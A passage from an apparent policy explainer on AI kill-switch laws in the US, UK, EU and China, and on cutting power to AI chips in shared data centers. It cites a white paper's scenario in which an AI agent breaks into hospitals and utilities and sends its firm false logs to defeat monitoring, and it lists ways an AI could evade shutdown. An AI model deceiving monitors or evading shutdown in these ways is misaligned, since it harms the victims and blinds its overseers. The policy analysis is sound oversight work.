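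The bill is also poorly suited to stopping training. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model still in training has no customers, so an order might stop a released model while its successor continued training in the next hall.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a related gap in the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing even though the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could narrow these gaps, because the bill lets it redefine which companies and systems are covered.

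The bill's provisions on verification are better. A company that receives an order must confirm that it has complied, and Homeland Security must then verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An inspector could check compliance with a power meter or a voltage test. However, the bill sets no deadline for verification and doesn't require monitoring afterward, so a company could pass the inspection and restart the system a week later.

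The company must also preserve the model's weights and its operating records, so it would have to save them before any power cut. This helps investigators, but it also leaves the company with everything it needs to restart.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its AI system, that is about 15% of its daily revenue, so paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force during an appeal.

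The bill protects users of the AI system but not others who share its building. The company must notify operators and users where practicable, and Homeland Security's rules may require the company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. When writing the rules, officials must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A hospital that only keeps its records in the same building isn't a user of the AI system, so the bill wouldn't require anyone to warn it.

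As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Kennedy said the companies would be responsible for using it, not the federal government, so the decision would rest with the party that loses most from a shutdown.

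On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He worried about medical software and search engines, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analyzing prescriptions. His objection blocked the request without a Senate vote on the bill itself. Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House.

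The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to covering AI training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before anyone was hurt, whereas an emergency order under Lieu's bill can only follow an incident. A suspended developer could comply by stopping the training job and leaving the chips on, so officials would still have to tell idle chips from working ones.

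As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to build a kill switch may not fall into any of these categories. A summary that Trahan released on November 19 describes a version that would instead preserve stricter state laws, but the sponsors hadn't published the text of that version by November 26.

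### California's vetoed shutdown clause

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The definition covered training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The bill didn't prescribe a method, so cutting the power would have been one way to comply. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

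The bill would have separately required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This matters in a shared building because the landlord usually controls the breakers. The law would at least have applied to the right party, though a cloud company would probably have met the requirement with software.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to shutdowns themselves. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law he signed a year later, has no shutdown clause.

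Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, with an executive order to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies and can't create a broad new duty for private companies, so a binding requirement would probably need another bill.

### Why grid laws are a poor fit

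Texas passed SB 6 after a surge in requests to connect data centers to its grid. The law covers customers that need 75 megawatts or more, enough for about 58,000 H100s. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts. The state's utility commission writes the detailed rules.

This gives officials a working physical control over very large data centers, which none of the AI bills do. But legislators designed it to save electricity. When a shortage threatens, the grid operator can have a large customer reduce its use or switch to its own backup generators. Both choices help the grid equally, but switching to generators would keep the AI chips running.

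The authority to disconnect customers under SB 6 would also end too soon. A shortage typically lasts hours, and once it ends the grid operator has no reason to keep a customer disconnected. Using SB 6 to enforce a halt of several months would go far beyond the law's purpose, and a court would probably agree. The law does not cover sites without a grid connection.

SB 6 would still help a verifier in one way, because it requires large customers to tell their utility about on-site backup generation that can supply at least half of their demand. Legislators wanted this information for managing shortages, but a list of generators is also the first thing inspectors need to check that a site has no power.

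Federal powers have similar limits. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of electricity in an emergency, such as a shortage. Another section covers attacks on the grid, but it applies only after the president declares an emergency, and each order lasts at most 15 days. That section might cover an AI system attacking power stations, but probably not one attacking hospitals.

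### Britain, the European Union and China

British lawmakers have come closest to proposing a legal power to close data centers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place larger data centers under security rules and put the communications regulator, Ofcom, in charge. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the government chose the size thresholds to capture sites whose disruption could do the most harm.

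An amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. The minister could direct the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems in them, according to *Alex Sobel's amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI. These options roughly correspond to a full and a partial shutdown. ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, which has more than ten supporters from several parties, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

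Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the proposal as targeting AI that poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. But if a minister closed a whole mixed-use facility, the order could interrupt essential services. An order limited to the AI systems would avoid this only if the operator could isolate them.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. His proposal suggests the Commons hadn't accepted Sobel's version.

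Clause 43 of the same bill lets ministers give regulated companies directions on national security. In February 2026 another Liberal Democrat, David Chadwick, proposed adding the power to make a company "remove, disable or modify hardware", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). With that wording, a minister could order a data center to unplug particular racks, which would suit a shared building better than closing the whole site.

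The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems safely, with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Both provisions deal with products, and neither involves the power supply. A separate energy directive requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use each year. That covers sites with as few as 385 H100s, but yearly figures are much too coarse to show when a training run stops.

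Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service, but this authority, too, is over software. Local governments in China plan power cuts for shortages and give hospitals, banks and similar customers priority for keeping their electricity. But a hospital may keep its records in a data center several miles away, where a plan based on the hospital's own meter doesn't protect them.

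### Could US officials cut the power today?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly enough. If companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. The table shows why each of the white paper's six escalating responses might fail:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The AI system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
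| 2. Cutting network access and passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI system has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been hacked |
| 5. Forcing a network disconnection | Internet and data center companies | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear authority |
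| 6. Disconnecting the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI system runs abroad |

In the paper's example, a medium-sized firm has adapted an AI agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, which runs on rented capacity in a data center that leases space to many companies.

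That last detail makes shared buildings central to a forced shutdown. Colgan and colleagues focus on places where finished models run, which are smaller and more numerous than training sites. A rogue agent could easily be running next to an unrelated company's payment servers, while a frontier training run would more likely have its own campus. Cutting power to a whole building to stop a rogue agent would therefore do more harm to bystanders than shutting down a training run, and there would be less time to protect them.

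The legal conclusion applies only to American law and to emergencies short of a national catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a catastrophe. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly copy itself elsewhere. An operator can still switch off its own chips to honor an agreement, because that requires no court order.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Kennedy's description of his bill fits this criticism well. The criticism is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability and officials to check that it was used. But that bill doesn't help officials find the right building, deal with its generators or protect its other tenants.

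Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes a more relaxed view from Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND Corporation. Vermeer calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". The two positions are compatible because Vermeer is discussing servers whose location is known and whose owner controls them, and he considers the same task almost impossible on a global scale. He also thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, since a shutdown costs them money and lets competitors get ahead. The main obstacle at a single site is therefore getting the operator to act, which a law could help with.

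### Choosing the right switch

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide kill switches into levels, from power and chips up to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organization technically able to carry out a shutdown order. At the infrastructure level, the owner could disconnect anything from one chip to an entire data center.

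The right measure depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's account or internet address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing might require several broader measures at once. To choose the least disruptive measure, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls each measure, how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

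This advice suits a mixed-use facility because it favors opening the breakers for two racks over cutting power to the whole building. But officials can do that only if someone has already mapped which breaker feeds which rack, since nobody can make that map in the first ten minutes of an emergency.

Suspending accounts or blocking internet addresses wouldn't affect a training run. Stopping the job in software would halt it, but the verifier would still have to watch the idle chips. If the parties to an agreed halt need proof that training has stopped, cutting power to all the AI chips may be the least disruptive measure that works.

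### What a rule for shared buildings would need

An order to cut power should go to both the AI developer and the company that controls the breakers, which are often different companies. It should name the chips that must lose power and every source that could feed them, including generators and batteries. Cooling and network equipment that other tenants need should stay on.

A rule could require any hall with more than, say, 1 megawatt of AI chips (about 770 H100s) to have its own power feed and meter. New buildings could comply from the start, and existing ones might get two or three years. An inspector can check a threshold based on power without knowing what the chips are doing.

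An inventory of critical services would require tenants to declare any service that people's safety or income depends on, because data center operators often don't know what their tenants' servers do. Texas's list of critical gas facilities was incomplete when a winter storm hit in February 2021. Utilities cut power to facilities whose owners hadn't registered them, and power plants then ran short of fuel.

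Every tenant has a reason to call its own service critical. The regulator could ask for evidence, such as the number of people affected after an hour of outage and the result of the last switch to a backup site. It would also need to keep the list of critical services secret, because attackers would find it very useful.

In an agreed halt, tenants could have weeks' notice to move. In an emergency they might have minutes, and a warning could also alert the AI system. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might compromise the computers officials use to send a shutdown order. Phone calls to a short list of hospitals and banks would be safer than a mass email. The list has to be on paper, unlike Daejeon's emergency manual.

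Once a year, the operator could run a drill by cutting the power feed to the AI chips and confirming that they shut down while everything else keeps running. If this took 46,000 H100s out of use for a day, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the operator would lose about $2.2 million. That is a noticeable cost, but small compared with the chips' value of more than $1 billion. The drill would also reveal any ordinary server plugged into the wrong circuit.

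The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. American courts have often denied compensation when officials destroyed property to stop a fire, so a bystander who lost business in a shutdown couldn't count on winning a lawsuit. Scher and colleagues mention the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes, but only as a way to move chips into monitored sites.

A government fund could pay bystanders promptly and then recover the money from any operator that had missed its deadline for separate circuits, which would give operators a reason to build them. Officials might also hesitate less to cut power if they knew that a hospital or shop would be paid for its losses, although money can't make up for a patient's missed treatment.

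To make compliance provable, the rule should define "off" as something an inspector can measure, such as a zero reading on the AI feed and a voltage test at randomly chosen racks. It should also set a deadline for the first inspection and require seals on the breakers and backup power sources afterward. If countries agreed to a halt, a foreign verifier would need the right to take part in inspections, which none of the domestic bills provide.

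The rule also has to say who may remove the seals, to avoid a wait like the one AWS had in the Emirates. A tenant whose servers lost power by mistake shouldn't have to wait for two governments to agree about the AI chips. The operator should therefore be able to reconnect the non-AI side as soon as an inspector confirms that the AI feed is still locked open.
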